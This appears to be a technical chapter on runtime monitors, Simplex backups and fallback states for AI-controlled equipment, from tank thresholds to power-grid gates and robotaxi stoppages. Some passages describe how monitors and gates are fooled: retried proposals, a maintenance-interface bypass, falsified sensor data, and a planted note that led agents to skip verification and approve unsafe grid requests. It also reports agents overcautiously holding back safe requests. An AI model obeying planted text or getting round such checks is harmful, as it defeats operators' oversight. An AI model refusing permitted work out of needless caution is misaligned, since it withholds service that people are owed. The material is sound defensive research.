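The emergency system is the last layer, so its threshold comes first. Its valve needs 18 seconds to close, during which the level can rise another 0.03 metres. If its sensor reads 0.10 metres too low, the true level at the moment of the trip is 0.10 metres above the threshold. The emergency trip must therefore be at or below

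$$10.00 - 0.10 - 0.03 = 9.87 \text{ metres}$$

The backup should take over early enough that the emergency system has no reason to act. It checks the level once a minute, the signal takes up to twenty seconds to get through, and the inlet valve needs forty seconds to close. That makes two minutes, in which the level can rise by 0.20 metres. In the worst case, the backup's sensor reads 0.10 metres too low and the emergency sensor reads 0.10 metres too high, so both errors count:

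$$9.87 - 0.10 - 0.20 - 0.10 = 9.47 \text{ metres}$$

The backup must take over below 9.47 metres, say at 9.45.

If the company set the takeover at 9.60 to use more of the tank, the true level could be 9.70 when the backup acts and 9.90 by the time the valve has closed. The tank would not overflow, but the emergency sensor could read 10.00, and the plant would shut down even though the backup had worked.

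Using separate sensors keeps the two systems independent but gives up 0.20 metres of usable tank. With a shared sensor, the error would be the same for both systems and would drop out of the second calculation, so the backup could wait until 9.67 metres. Sharing might also save money, but if the one sensor stuck, neither system would act.

### Switching too often

The backup is usually slower or less useful than the AI, so every unnecessary switch reduces performance. For Nesti's robot, the researchers kept the safety zones at the sides small because the corridor was only two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops. That was reasonable for a robot whose network normally drives at no more than 1 metre a second, but it also shows how needless stops put pressure on people to shrink safety margins.

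At the tank, poorly chosen settings can cause needless switches to the backup even if every part works. The filter lets the level rise gradually towards 9.47 metres, but the backup takes over at 9.45. If the AI keeps commanding more solvent, the level rises from 8.97 metres to the takeover level in about 32 minutes. The filter's limit should therefore be somewhat below the takeover level, perhaps at 9.40 metres.

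*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses needless stops in self-driving cars. An earlier design from the same group uses a simple, verified obstacle detector based on lidar, which measures distances with laser light. If the AI misses an obstacle, the safety layer stops the car. But the detector has no information about where the lanes are, so the car also brakes for objects beside its path.

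The new design lets the safety layer use the AI's estimate of the lane boundaries. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane but only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane. The researchers tested both designs in a simulator, in ten runs each, with an AI they had made blind to obstacles. With an obstacle in the car's lane, the car crashed every time under the AI alone and never crashed with either safety layer. With an obstacle in the next lane, the car completed one of ten runs with the old design and seven of ten with the new one.

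In a separate test, the safety layer sent information about the missed obstacle to the AI's planner, which could then plan again before the brakes came on. The car completed 29 of 39 runs.

Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from using unverified AI output. Bansal and colleagues argue that the layer can use such output if it does not feed into the function whose faults the layer guards against. For example, a layer that guards against faults in obstacle detection can use lane detection output, because obstacle detection does not depend on it. The layer should not use output from an earlier processing step that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault there could cause errors in both the AI and the safety layer.

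The argument holds only if the lane estimates are correct. In the experiment, the same end-to-end network produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections, using the same camera and lidar. The paper treats the two outputs as independent because neither is an input to the other, but a fault in a shared part of the network could plausibly corrupt both. By the paper's calculation, the new design would then be more likely to crash than the old one, though still less likely than the AI alone. The guarantee also applies only when obstacles are stationary and the sensors work, which excludes much ordinary traffic.

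Another problem is chattering, which is rapid switching back and forth. If the backup took over and handed back at the same level, 9.45 metres, small errors in the readings would make the valve open and close repeatedly while the level hardly moved. Safety filters can also chatter near a limit, and chattering wears out actuators. Setting the handback threshold below the takeover threshold prevents this. The tank's sensor can be off by 0.10 metres either way, so its reading can change by 0.20 metres while the level stays the same, and the AI should not resume above 9.25 metres. Resuming at 9.00 metres would be better, because the AI would then have at least a few minutes before the next takeover. A minimum holding time, such as the three seconds for the hot-water valve, also helps.

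Some designs avoid abrupt switches by mixing the two controllers' commands and gradually giving the backup more weight. The mixture is harder to verify than either controller alone, and the commands can conflict. For example, if the AI steers left around a post and the backup steers right, the averaged command sends the vehicle straight into the post.

### Switching too late

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) provides the best evidence here of how a correct proof can fail on real equipment. The paper's delivery robot has to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. It has two backup controllers, which are differently tuned versions of one path-following method. The slower version can recover from more situations, and the faster one usually gets the robot back to its path sooner. Typically the slower one begins the recovery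 and the faster one finishes it.

The researchers first tested this in a simulation that used the same equations as their proof. In every run, they reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. Across 1,000 runs for each set-up, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path. With both backups available, the main controller could stay in command until the robot was 0.44 metres off the path on average, compared with 0.41 or 0.39 metres with only one. The monitor only had to look one control cycle ahead, or a twentieth of a second.

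Looking one cycle ahead was far from enough on the real robot, which strayed by up to 11.4 metres. The equations omitted effects such as wheel slip and motor delays, so the monitor still classified the robot as safe when it was already leaving the region from which a backup could rescue it.

| How far ahead the monitor looks | Largest deviation, slower backup | Largest deviation, faster backup | Both backups |
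|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle (0.05 s) | 11.4 m | 9.5 m | 10.8 m |
| 5 cycles (0.25 s) | 1.7 m | 2.3 m | 2.0 m |
| 10 cycles (0.5 s) | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 cycles (0.75 s) | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

At ten cycles, the robot stayed within its limit in all 86 interventions when only one of the two backups was available. When both were available, it broke the limit in 3 of 43, and Jäger and colleagues traced these failures to switches directly to the faster backup. Adding a second verified backup made the robot less safe at that setting because each extra handover could start a controller outside its own recoverable region.

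With a twelve-cycle look-ahead, the robot then drove three times along an urban test track under the control of a neural network trained on human driving, and stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. But the researchers found a suitable look-ahead through trial and error rather than from the proof, and another floor surface or a heavier load might need a different one.

The tank's thresholds also depend on a model, in which the level never rises faster than 0.10 metres a minute. If two supply pumps run at once, the level might rise twice as fast. It could then rise another 0.40 metres after the backup takes over, so a takeover at 9.45 metres could end with a true level of 9.95 metres. That is just short of an overflow, and the emergency system would probably trip. If the backup fails, the emergency system may not trip until the true level is 9.97 metres, and the level rises another 0.06 metres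 while its valve closes. The tank then overflows by 3 centimetres, although the emergency system met its specification. To handle the doubled flow, the emergency system would have to trip at 9.84 metres and the backup would have to take over below 9.24 metres.

The hot-water tank's shield has the same weakness. Its calculation ignores any behaviour that its model rules out, so its guarantee no longer applies if the inflow exceeds 2 litres a second. A simple alarm that compares the measured rise with the assumed maximum may be the most useful protection against a wrong model. An interlock that stops the two pumps from running together would be better still.

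### When the safety argument survives a new AI

Developers often retrain and replace learned components. Filters, shields and Simplex are appealing in large part because the safety argument could rest entirely on these safeguards, so a company could install a new model without redoing the argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves under which conditions this works.

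The safeguard has to determine the whole set of permitted actions from its own information, without relying on anything the AI tells it, and that set must contain no unsafe action. The AI must have no other route to the actuators. If it proposes anything outside the set, a verified backup has to take over. Wan and colleagues then show that

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta$$

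Γ is the probability that the safeguard's estimate of the state is wrong at some point during the run. Each ε is the probability that the check makes an error at one step, which is zero if the check is an exact calculation. η covers the other ways the verified design can fail, including failures of the backup. No term depends on the AI, so a worse AI puts the backup in control more often but does not change the bound. The bound holds even if the AI knows the true state of the plant and is trying to cause an accident, or if someone swaps the AI halfway through the run.

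It is easy to break these conditions without noticing. Suppose a statistical test examines each proposed action separately and wrongly approves 5% of the unsafe ones. That may look acceptable for an AI that makes one proposal. But many AI planners try again after a rejection, and if the test's errors are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* unsafe proposals gets through is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k$$

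This probability is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty, even if the AI has no bad intent. Retrying does not raise the probability if the test always makes the same error in the same situation, but few designers will know how far that is true of their test. Synergistic Simplex also lets the AI try again, which does no harm provided that its check never approves an unsafe action.

Another mistake is to waive the check when the AI reports high confidence, since a new version may report high confidence about everything. The AI can also bypass the check through a maintenance interface that moves the valve, if it can reach that interface. However, the AI can safely narrow the range that the safeguard permits. If the safeguard permits openings up to 50% and the AI suggests staying between 20% and 40%, following the suggestion keeps the valve within the safeguard's limit.

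The tank's overflow calculation does not meet these conditions, even if the filter does, because its starting rate of 0.5 a year applies only to one particular AI. The company has to measure a new version's rate before relying on the old result, unless the backup and the emergency system are good enough for the highest rate of demands that any AI could produce.

The guarantee also covers only the limits that somebody wrote down. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty instructions, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. A Simplex monitor that checked for collisions and similar dangers detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission raised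 the completion rate to 73%, but the car still entered a restricted area in 15% of runs, down from 31%.

Finally, a safeguard is limited by the information it receives. Suppose foam makes the level sensor read 6 metres whether the level is really 6 or 8.5. Filling at full speed for twenty minutes is safe at 6 metres but causes an overflow at 8.5. Wan and colleagues prove that if two situations produce identical readings but require different decisions, the probability of wrongly allowing the action in one and the probability of wrongly refusing it in the other add up to at least 1. However elaborate its software, a safeguard that allows the filling 95% of the time when the level is 6 metres must therefore also allow it at least 95% of the time when the level is 8.5.

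Engineers can design the tank so that foam never forms, or the safeguard can allow only commands that are safe at both levels. Five minutes of filling would be acceptable, but the true level could then be 9 metres, so the AI could do this only a few times. After that, the backup has to take over, unless the plant has a second sensor that foam does not affect.

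## Detecting misbehaviour with evidence the AI does not share

A runtime monitor needs evidence that something is wrong before it can take control from the AI. If that evidence comes from sensors and records that the AI also uses, one fault can mislead both the monitor and the AI. For example, if foam caused the tank's level sensor to give a false reading, a monitor that relied on that sensor would let the AI keep filling the tank.

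### What a monitor can watch

The simplest monitor compares readings with fixed physical limits. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested this on recordings from a facility that circulates liquid sodium, after altering the readings to imitate nine kinds of cyberattack at four levels of severity. The monitor raised no false alarms, but for a typical kind of attack it flagged none of the altered readings at the three milder levels and only 11% at the most severe.

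A monitor can also check the AI's outputs. If the AI orders the inlet open and shut every few seconds, or if two versions of the model give very different commands for the same readings, something is probably wrong. But a network can produce a steady, confident output from a bad input, so some monitors compare the inputs with the training data. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, adds a further thing to monitor, which is the network's internal representation of the situation. A camera image may look normal and lead to a confident answer even when the network has missed the features it usually relies on.

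Finally, a monitor can compare the readings with a model of the plant. With the drain shut and the inlet half open, the tank's level should rise by 0.05 metres a minute. If the reading has not moved after five minutes, it is 0.25 metres short. Normal sensor error can explain only 0.20 metres, so the sensor, the valve or the model must be wrong. This check would reveal the foam if it formed while the tank was filling, but not the true level.

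Each method misses some problems. One of Blakely's detectors scored readings by how fast they changed, so it rated a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one, whose readings always fluctuate a little. Detectors that compared each reading with its normal level caught the same fault easily. When Blakely replaced live readings with older ones from the same plant, even the best detectors flagged almost nothing.

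### Unfamiliar inputs and drift

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, disturbed its flights in nine ways and tested eight detectors on the results. Several detectors were good at recognising corrupted readings and abrupt changes of conditions, but had much more trouble with delayed readings and with changes in how the craft responded to commands. Delayed readings are plausibly harder to detect because a reading that arrives late may be ordinary in itself.

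Networks can also fail on familiar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model that never learned one traffic sign because its developers had tuned it for the highest overall score. A detector that looks for unfamiliar images is unlikely to flag that sign.

An alarm threshold set on one dataset may perform differently on another. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robots controlled by networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. One type of monitor, set for 5% false alarms, gave 26.5%. Each monitor also raised its alarm too late for the robot to recover in more than half of the failures where the researchers could check this. However, the last chance to recover often came early, and in one group of tests even alarms raised at random times missed it about 73% of the time.

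A monitor that adjusts its alarm threshold as conditions change can miss most failures if it also learns from failed runs. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a robot monitor that updated its threshold only after successful runs flagged 94% of failing runs, with 8% false alarms. When it updated after every run, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but it flagged only 29% of failing runs, presumably because the threshold had adapted to the failures. Updating only after successful runs still produced false alarms on 19% to 37% of successful runs when several kinds of drift occurred together.

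Detectors for slow drift usually compare a recent batch of data with a reference batch. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five common detectors for 30 simulated days on income data that was not drifting. The population stability index, a measure popular in industry, raised an alarm every day when it had 50 records a day, but on fewer than two days in 30 when it had 200. Another detector hardly ever gave a false alarm, but it also missed nearly all of the drift that Singh introduced later.

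*What Changed?* (2026) tried to tune several drift detectors so that they gave no false alarms on stable data. At that setting, one missed every drift in a standard test series and another missed 60%. Two others gave false alarms at every setting. These tests did not use plant data, but Blakely's results also suggest caution. The better of two neural detectors flagged nearly all the altered readings from a drifting sensor in a simulated chemical plant, but only 10% at the real facility. Older statistical methods caught them in both places.

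Simulation may not be the whole reason, because the two plants differed in other ways. The real facility ran steadily almost all the time, which suits simple statistics. Blakely expects learned detectors to do better in plants that often start up, shut down or change products. A technician with a flow meter may give a clearer answer about a worn inlet valve at the tank than any of these programs.

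### Why most alarms are false

A detector that decides every 30 seconds, as many of Blakely's did, makes 2,880 decisions a day. If 0.1% of them are false positives, it gives about three false alarms a day, or 1,051 a year. The tank's AI starts only 0.5 overflows a year. Even if the detector catches all of those, the share of alarms that are genuine is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 1051} \approx 0.0005$$

or about one in 2,100. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the detector could give only one false positive in about two million decisions. That is two years of operation, so a short trial cannot establish whether a detector is good enough.

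The monitor could wait for two positive results in a row, which would cut false alarms to about one a year if false positives were independent. They tend to come in runs, because the cause of the first is often still present 30 seconds later, so the actual reduction would be smaller. The level could also rise by another 0.05 metres during the wait.

Singh warns that engineers begin to ignore or disable monitors that keep raising false alarms. The response to an alarm should therefore depend on how often that alarm is false. Three false alarms a day at the tank would be a nuisance if each one switched control to a backup controller, as in a Simplex architecture, but they would make the plant useless if each one caused an emergency shutdown.

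### When safeguards fail together

The tank's original estimate of 0.0005 overflows a year assumed that the backup controller (1 failure in 10) and the safety system (1 in 100) fail independently. Suppose the company saves money by connecting both to one level sensor, and the sensor is silently faulty 2% of the time, or about a week a year. During that week neither safeguard acts:

$$0.5 \times (0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.1 \times 0.01) \approx 0.0105$$

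The tank now overflows about once in 95 years instead of once in 2,000. A better backup or safety system would hardly help, because the sensor alone contributes 0.01 overflows a year. Two sensors of the same poor quality would bring the total down to about 0.0018 a year if their faults were independent. But two sensors of the same type might both misread foam, so buying a second one does not guarantee independent faults.

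Software has a similar problem. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and the researchers then ran all of them on a million more.

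Twenty-three of the programs gave the right answer on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

The programmers had independently made similar mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others considered only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The programs that failed together came from both universities, so shared teaching does not explain the result.

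Knight and Leveson studied one fairly small problem, and most of their programmers had little professional experience. They conclude only that voting may be less reliable than predicted by a calculation that assumes versions fail independently, not that it is useless. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying the technique again now that language models have made programs easy to write. If one model writes every version, the versions seem even more likely to share mistakes.

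### Gates that use the agent's own data

The same question arises when a safety gate checks the commands of a language-model agent. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a gate that simulates each command proposed for a power grid and releases it only if the simulated grid stays within its limits. Rafy tested it on a small simulated grid with 500 proposals from a program that usually chose unsafe commands. The gate released none of the 421 unsafe proposals.

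Rafy notes that this result only confirms that the gate follows its own rule, because the gate and the test used the same grid model to classify commands as unsafe. When the true loads differed from the measured ones by up to 20%, the gate accepted 5.63% of unsafe commands. When the power lines could carry 20% less than their ratings in the model, it accepted 30.09%. Load errors partly cancel out, whereas overstated line ratings make every line appear safer than it is.

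*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) goes further and lets an attacker falsify the data. The study simulates a local distribution grid with 123 nodes and 26 solar installations. An agent handles requests to let some installations feed in more power. This raises the voltage, which must stay within 5% of its nominal value. Xia generated 1,654 requests that would bring the voltage close to the upper limit, about half of which would push it slightly over.

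The ordinary gate uses the same estimate of the grid's condition as the agent. With correct data, it approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. When the attacker falsified the solar installations' reports to make the voltage appear lower, the gate approved 95% of unsafe requests. Its tests for bad data seldom caught the attack because the grid had few other measurements to check the false ones against.

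Xia's alternative gate applies the ordinary checks first. It then reads up to four smart meters that the attacker does not control, and requires at each one that

$$\text{measured voltage} + \text{predicted rise} \le \text{limit}$$

Finally, it carries out a quarter or half of the requested change and compares the actual rise with the predicted one.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under false data | Safe requests rejected with correct data |
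|---|---|---|
| Same data as the agent | 95% | 3% |
| Same data, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Same data, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Asks the solar installations again | 94% | 3% |
| Compares independent meters with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Adds the predicted rise to independent meter readings | 3.2% | 21% |
| The same, plus a small trial change | 3.1% | 22% |

The 3.1% comes from 147 unsafe requests, so the true rate could be about 1% to 7%. The gate approved none of the requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%.

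It also rejected 22% of safe requests. That would be a high rate in daily operation, but every safe request in the study was within 1% of the limit, and most of the rejected ones were even closer. Xia expects almost no rejections further from the limit. Safety margins performed much worse. The 1% margin rejected every safe request and still let through more than a fifth of the unsafe ones.

The gate's performance also depended heavily on how it used the meters. Comparing their readings with the estimate worked poorly because the attacker could confine the false values to a few places and hide them within the meters' normal error. Xia also tried adding the four readings to the data used to compute the estimate. This method approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct check, when both were tuned to reject the same share of safe requests. The true readings had moved the estimate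 only about a sixth of the way back towards the truth. Giving the solar data much less weight closed most of the gap, but to do that an operator must decide in advance which data to distrust.

### Attacks adapted to each gate

Xia then let the attacker study each gate and tailor the attack to it. The alternative gate initially approved 87% of unsafe requests. Its voltage readings were independent, but it still predicted the voltage rise partly from the solar installations' own reports. Xia changed the prediction to start from the operator's commanded settings, which made practically no difference in normal operation.

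After this change, adapted attacks got 20% of unsafe requests past the alternative gate, compared with 78% past the gate that added the meter readings to its estimate. For requests that would exceed the limit by more than 0.5%, the figures were 1.7% and 43%. The alternative gate is clearly better, but 20% is still a lot, and the attacker in the study chose from a limited set of attacks.

The gates also made mistakes without an attacker. When the grid's records listed a solar installation on the wrong one of the three phases, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the alternative gate 12%. The meters were less independent here because the same records also list each meter's phase. The small trial had added almost nothing against false data, but it was more useful in this case, since the alternative gate approved 28% of unsafe requests without it.

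### Whether agents check for themselves

Xia tested three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) as agents that could look at the estimate, read the independent meters and run a small trial. With no gate and no instructions to verify, the agents read the meters in 89% to 100% of runs, and under false data none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests caused a violation. This contradicted Xia's prediction that language-model agents would be misled in the same way as the ordinary gate. The agents were also rather cautious, releasing only 68% to 76% of the power in safe requests, while a simple script that trusted the estimate released 96% behind the alternative gate.

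Xia disrupted some agents' checking by planting a note in the data stating that verification was unnecessary. Haiku approved 2 of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter, Sonnet approved one after reading meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. When Xia applied the alternative gate to these decisions, it blocked all three unsafe approvals.

In a further experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool. Haiku did so in 93% of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Making the gate compulsory did not reduce violations, and nearly all the remaining ones came from requests the gate had wrongly approved. By contrast, a script that never called the gate caused 72 violations when the gate was optional and none when it was compulsory, because then none of its requests went through.

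A compulsory gate therefore adds little for an agent that already checks carefully. It is useful in case a new version is careless or a planted note works better than Xia's. The agent tests covered one grid and one family of models, with at most 50 cases in each condition, and the attackers did not adapt to the agents' own checks.

### What this means for the tank

A pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank responds to the weight of the liquid, so foam would not affect the reading it gives the monitor. The gauge's signal should not pass through the AI's computer. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves, for a model of mobile networks, that if the trusted measurements alone are enough to determine whether the system is safe, an attacker can falsify all the others without defeating the monitor.

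The monitor should use the gauge to check the safety claim directly. Suppose the AI, misled by foam, asks for twenty minutes at full flow. The monitor adds the predicted rise of 2 metres to the gauge's 8.5 metres, gets 10.5 metres and refuses the request, without having to judge whether the other sensor's reading of 6 metres is plausible. It should calculate the 2 metres from the requested valve opening and the known flow of the supply pump, because using the AI's own forecast would bring back the dependence that Xia had to remove.

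The gauge reading alone cannot show whether that prediction is right, but a small trial can reveal, for example, that a second supply pump is running. Five minutes at full flow should add 0.5 metres but adds 1 metre with two pumps, a difference too large for sensor error to explain. The trial has to be harmless even if the model is wrong, so the tank needs at least a metre of room beforehand. Xia's trials briefly pushed the voltage over its limit in 0.1% of the cases with wrong phase records. A trial also tests only the conditions at the time, so the monitor has to repeat it to catch a second pump that starts a minute later.

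## Choosing the safe state: stop, slow down or keep running

When a monitor rejects the AI's command, the system still needs another way to control the equipment. At the solvent tank, the backup controller closes the inlet. This prevents an overflow, but the hazard analysis showed that it can be unsafe for other reasons.

### Now, in a minute and in an hour

A designer can test a proposed safe state by asking what harm follows if the equipment enters it now, and if it is still there in a minute or in an hour. Suppose the tank's inlet closes when the level is 3 metres, while the drain pump keeps lowering the level by 0.05 metres a minute. At first nothing bad happens. After some minutes the supply pump may overheat because it is pushing against a shut valve. After an hour the tank is empty and the drain pump runs dry.

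A better fallback stops the supply pump, closes the inlet and stops the drain pump before the tank is empty. The tank can then stand for days, unless something downstream needs the solvent. If the solvent cools a chemical reaction, stopping the drain pump could be the most dangerous option. The pump should then keep running, which leaves an hour to shut down the reaction before the tank is empty.

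The designer also has to ask how long the fallback can last on its own power, data and communications. The shortest of these sets the limit:

$$t_{\text{fallback}} = \min(t_{\text{power}},\ t_{\text{data}},\ t_{\text{communications}})$$

For example, a backup controller might have a four-hour battery and a six-hour demand forecast, but need confirmation from the control room every thirty minutes. If the link to the control room fails, this fallback lasts thirty minutes, which is enough only if someone can repair the fault or move the plant to a more durable state in that time.

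A railway accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, did not involve AI, but it shows what can happen when nobody asks how long a stopped system will stay safe. One night in July 2013, a driver parked an oil train on a slope with too few handbrakes set, so it also depended on air brakes that a running locomotive kept under pressure. The locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down. The air slowly leaked out, and about an hour later the train rolled into the town, where the derailment and fire killed 47 people.

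### Holding the last setting or going back to the old controller

The easiest fallback to build is to keep the AI's last command. If the inlet stays half open with the drain shut, the tank's level rises by 0.05 metres a minute. It reaches the backup's takeover level of 9.45 metres in 69 minutes if it starts at 6 metres, but in nine minutes if it starts at 9 metres. How long it is acceptable to hold the last command therefore depends on the remaining room and the rate of change, and a timer should end the hold well before that time runs out.

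Holding a setpoint is usually safer than holding an actuator in one position. If the AI's last instruction was "keep the level at 6 metres", a local controller keeps adjusting the valve as the drain flow changes, whereas a valve held at 50% does not respond. In a building, holding a temperature setpoint of 20 degrees may be fine for a whole weekend.

Holding the last command is dangerous when something accumulates, as in the tank, or when conditions change faster than anyone can step in. A car that holds its steering angle for one second at 50 kilometres an hour travels 14 metres, which is enough to leave its lane in a bend. Holding the last command is also dangerous if that command was wrong. A plant can guard against that by returning to a setting from before the trouble began, or to a fixed cautious one.

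The other common choice is to return control to the conventional automation that ran the plant before, as in the Trane cooling trials. This only works if someone has maintained the old controller and kept it ready to take over. A PID controller, for example, adds up past errors in its integral term. Suppose the AI has deliberately kept a tank's level 0.5 metres below the old controller's setpoint for three hours, with the valve 40% open. If the old controller has been adding up that gap throughout, with an integral gain of 1% per metre per minute, its integral term has reached 90%. Its proportional term adds another 10%, so it opens the valve fully as soon as it takes over.

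The remedy is to reset the integral term at the handover so that the first command equals the current one (leaving out the derivative term):

$$K_i \int e\,dt = u_{\text{now}} - K_p e = 40\% - 10\% = 30\%$$

The valve then starts from where it was and moves gradually.

### What each kind of equipment can fall back to

Safe degradation means a planned step down to a simpler or slower mode of operation when part of the system fails. The steps differ between sectors mostly because the effects of stopping differ. These sequences are simplified, and a serious fault can require going straight to the last step.

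| | First step down | Next step | Last resort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process plant | Conventional controllers hold the last approved setpoints | Operators reduce production | Shut down |
| Train | A driver takes over, and automatic protection still enforces signals | The train continues at a speed that lets the driver stop for anything visible | Brake to a stop |
| Robotaxi | It drives more slowly, on simpler roads, and takes no new passengers | It leaves the road at the next suitable place | Stop in the lane |
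| Airliner | A conventional autopilot holds heading and altitude | The pilots fly by hand, with fewer automatic protections | Land as soon as possible |
| Power grid | Conventional software and operators call on reserves | Relays disconnect some customers | Split the grid into parts that can survive separately |

A process plant can often shut down, but shutting down has its own risks. Hot equipment contracts as it cools, and some materials solidify in the pipes. Restarting can be worse, because operators rarely do it and many alarms and limits are set for steady running. In 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit when they overfilled a tower while its level gauge showed the level falling. The resulting explosion killed 15 people. If a monitor shuts a plant down over every doubtful reading, each shutdown also leads to a restart.

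A train can usually brake, and its brakes are normally fail-safe, so a loss of air pressure applies them. But where it stops still matters. A train on fire in a tunnel should leave it before stopping, if it can. Passengers may also climb out onto the track if a train stands between stations for hours on a hot day.

An airliner can't stop in the air. Its safe state is on the ground, which may be hours away if it is over an ocean, so whatever keeps it flying has to be fail-operational. A learned component that suggests a more economical route can simply switch off, because the conventional autopilot can keep flying the existing route. If the learned component moves the control surfaces directly, the aircraft needs a second controller that can take over immediately and fly it to a runway. A small drone can stop and hover, but only for the few minutes its battery lasts.

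A power grid has to match supply and demand continuously. Holding the last order for reserve power works for a short time, but if demand then rises by 10 megawatts a minute, the grid is 200 megawatts short after twenty minutes. Disconnecting some customers does real harm, but it can prevent a general blackout, and restarting a grid after a complete shutdown can take many hours. No valve or breaker can put the whole grid into a harmless state, so an AI such as Swissgrid's needs a backup that can keep choosing and activating reserves.

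Choosing a safe state is harder for cars. Like a train, a car can stop within seconds, but it may stop in the middle of traffic.

### Where a driverless car may stop

The industry calls a car's safe state the minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the engineering standard that also sets the levels of driving automation, defines this as a stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. A car can reach a stable stop in a parking space, on the hard shoulder or in a traffic lane, but these places are far from equally safe.

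The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the standard to set a minimum. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he says that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably count as level 3 rather than level 4. A level 4 car must handle its own fallback, while a level 3 car may rely on a person. That classification would matter commercially because a robotaxi has no driver to rely on.

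A single car stopped in a bad place is often just a nuisance. *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (Guzman, 2023) describes a car from Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, that stopped in the middle of a San Francisco intersection for no apparent reason. Other drivers honked and went around it. Moving out of the way can avoid this kind of obstruction, and Cruise's cars had a manoeuvre for doing so.

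### Cruise, October 2023: pulling over after a crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet (about 6 metres) and leaving her critically injured. OccupySF's *‘Stuck and Confused’ Waymo Robotaxis Snarl San Francisco Traffic During Massive Blackout* adds that California's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxi services, accused Cruise of covering up details.

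Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side impact because it clears the lane and protects the passengers. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision.

The manoeuvre required accurate information about what the car had hit and what was around and beneath it. The collision was evidence that the car's model of its surroundings might be wrong, yet the fallback relied on that model. Staying put required much less information. It would have blocked a lane for some minutes, but emergency crews were going to block it anyway.

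A cautious rule would keep the car still after contact with a person, or with anything it cannot identify, until someone has looked. The rule will sometimes leave a car blocking traffic because of a plastic crate. That seems acceptable when moving could mean driving over someone, provided that help comes soon and only a few cars do this at once.

### Wuhan, March 2026: stopping in the lane

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, began to stop in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis suffer mass malfunction on Wuhan roads* (2026) reports that the stoppages started at 8:57 p.m. and that the city's fleet had more than 1,000 cars as of late 2024. A traffic police officer said in a video cited by Reuters (2026) that at least 100 cars were affected.

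FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a report on the service's later return, describes one passenger whose car stopped just after a turn. The screen displayed instructions to stay inside with the seatbelt on and a message that staff would arrive within about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, and the passenger pressed the SOS button. An agent blamed a network fault and said it was fine to get out.

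Other robotaxis had stopped amid moving traffic. Their doors could open, but many passengers thought it too dangerous to get out, Financial News (2026) reported. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that some passengers spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before traffic police freed them, and that several vehicles ran into the backs of stopped robotaxis. After one such crash, the authorities held both sides partly liable, according to ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026). Police said nobody was injured.

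The cause is still uncertain. The preliminary police finding was "system failure". The hundred-day article says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimal risk" strategy of stopping in place, but it gives no source. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suspected either a cloud communication problem or a flaw in the algorithms. A lost connection fits what the agent told the passenger and would explain why so many cars stopped together. But faulty data from the cloud, or a software bug that appeared in many cars at once, could have looked the same to onlookers.

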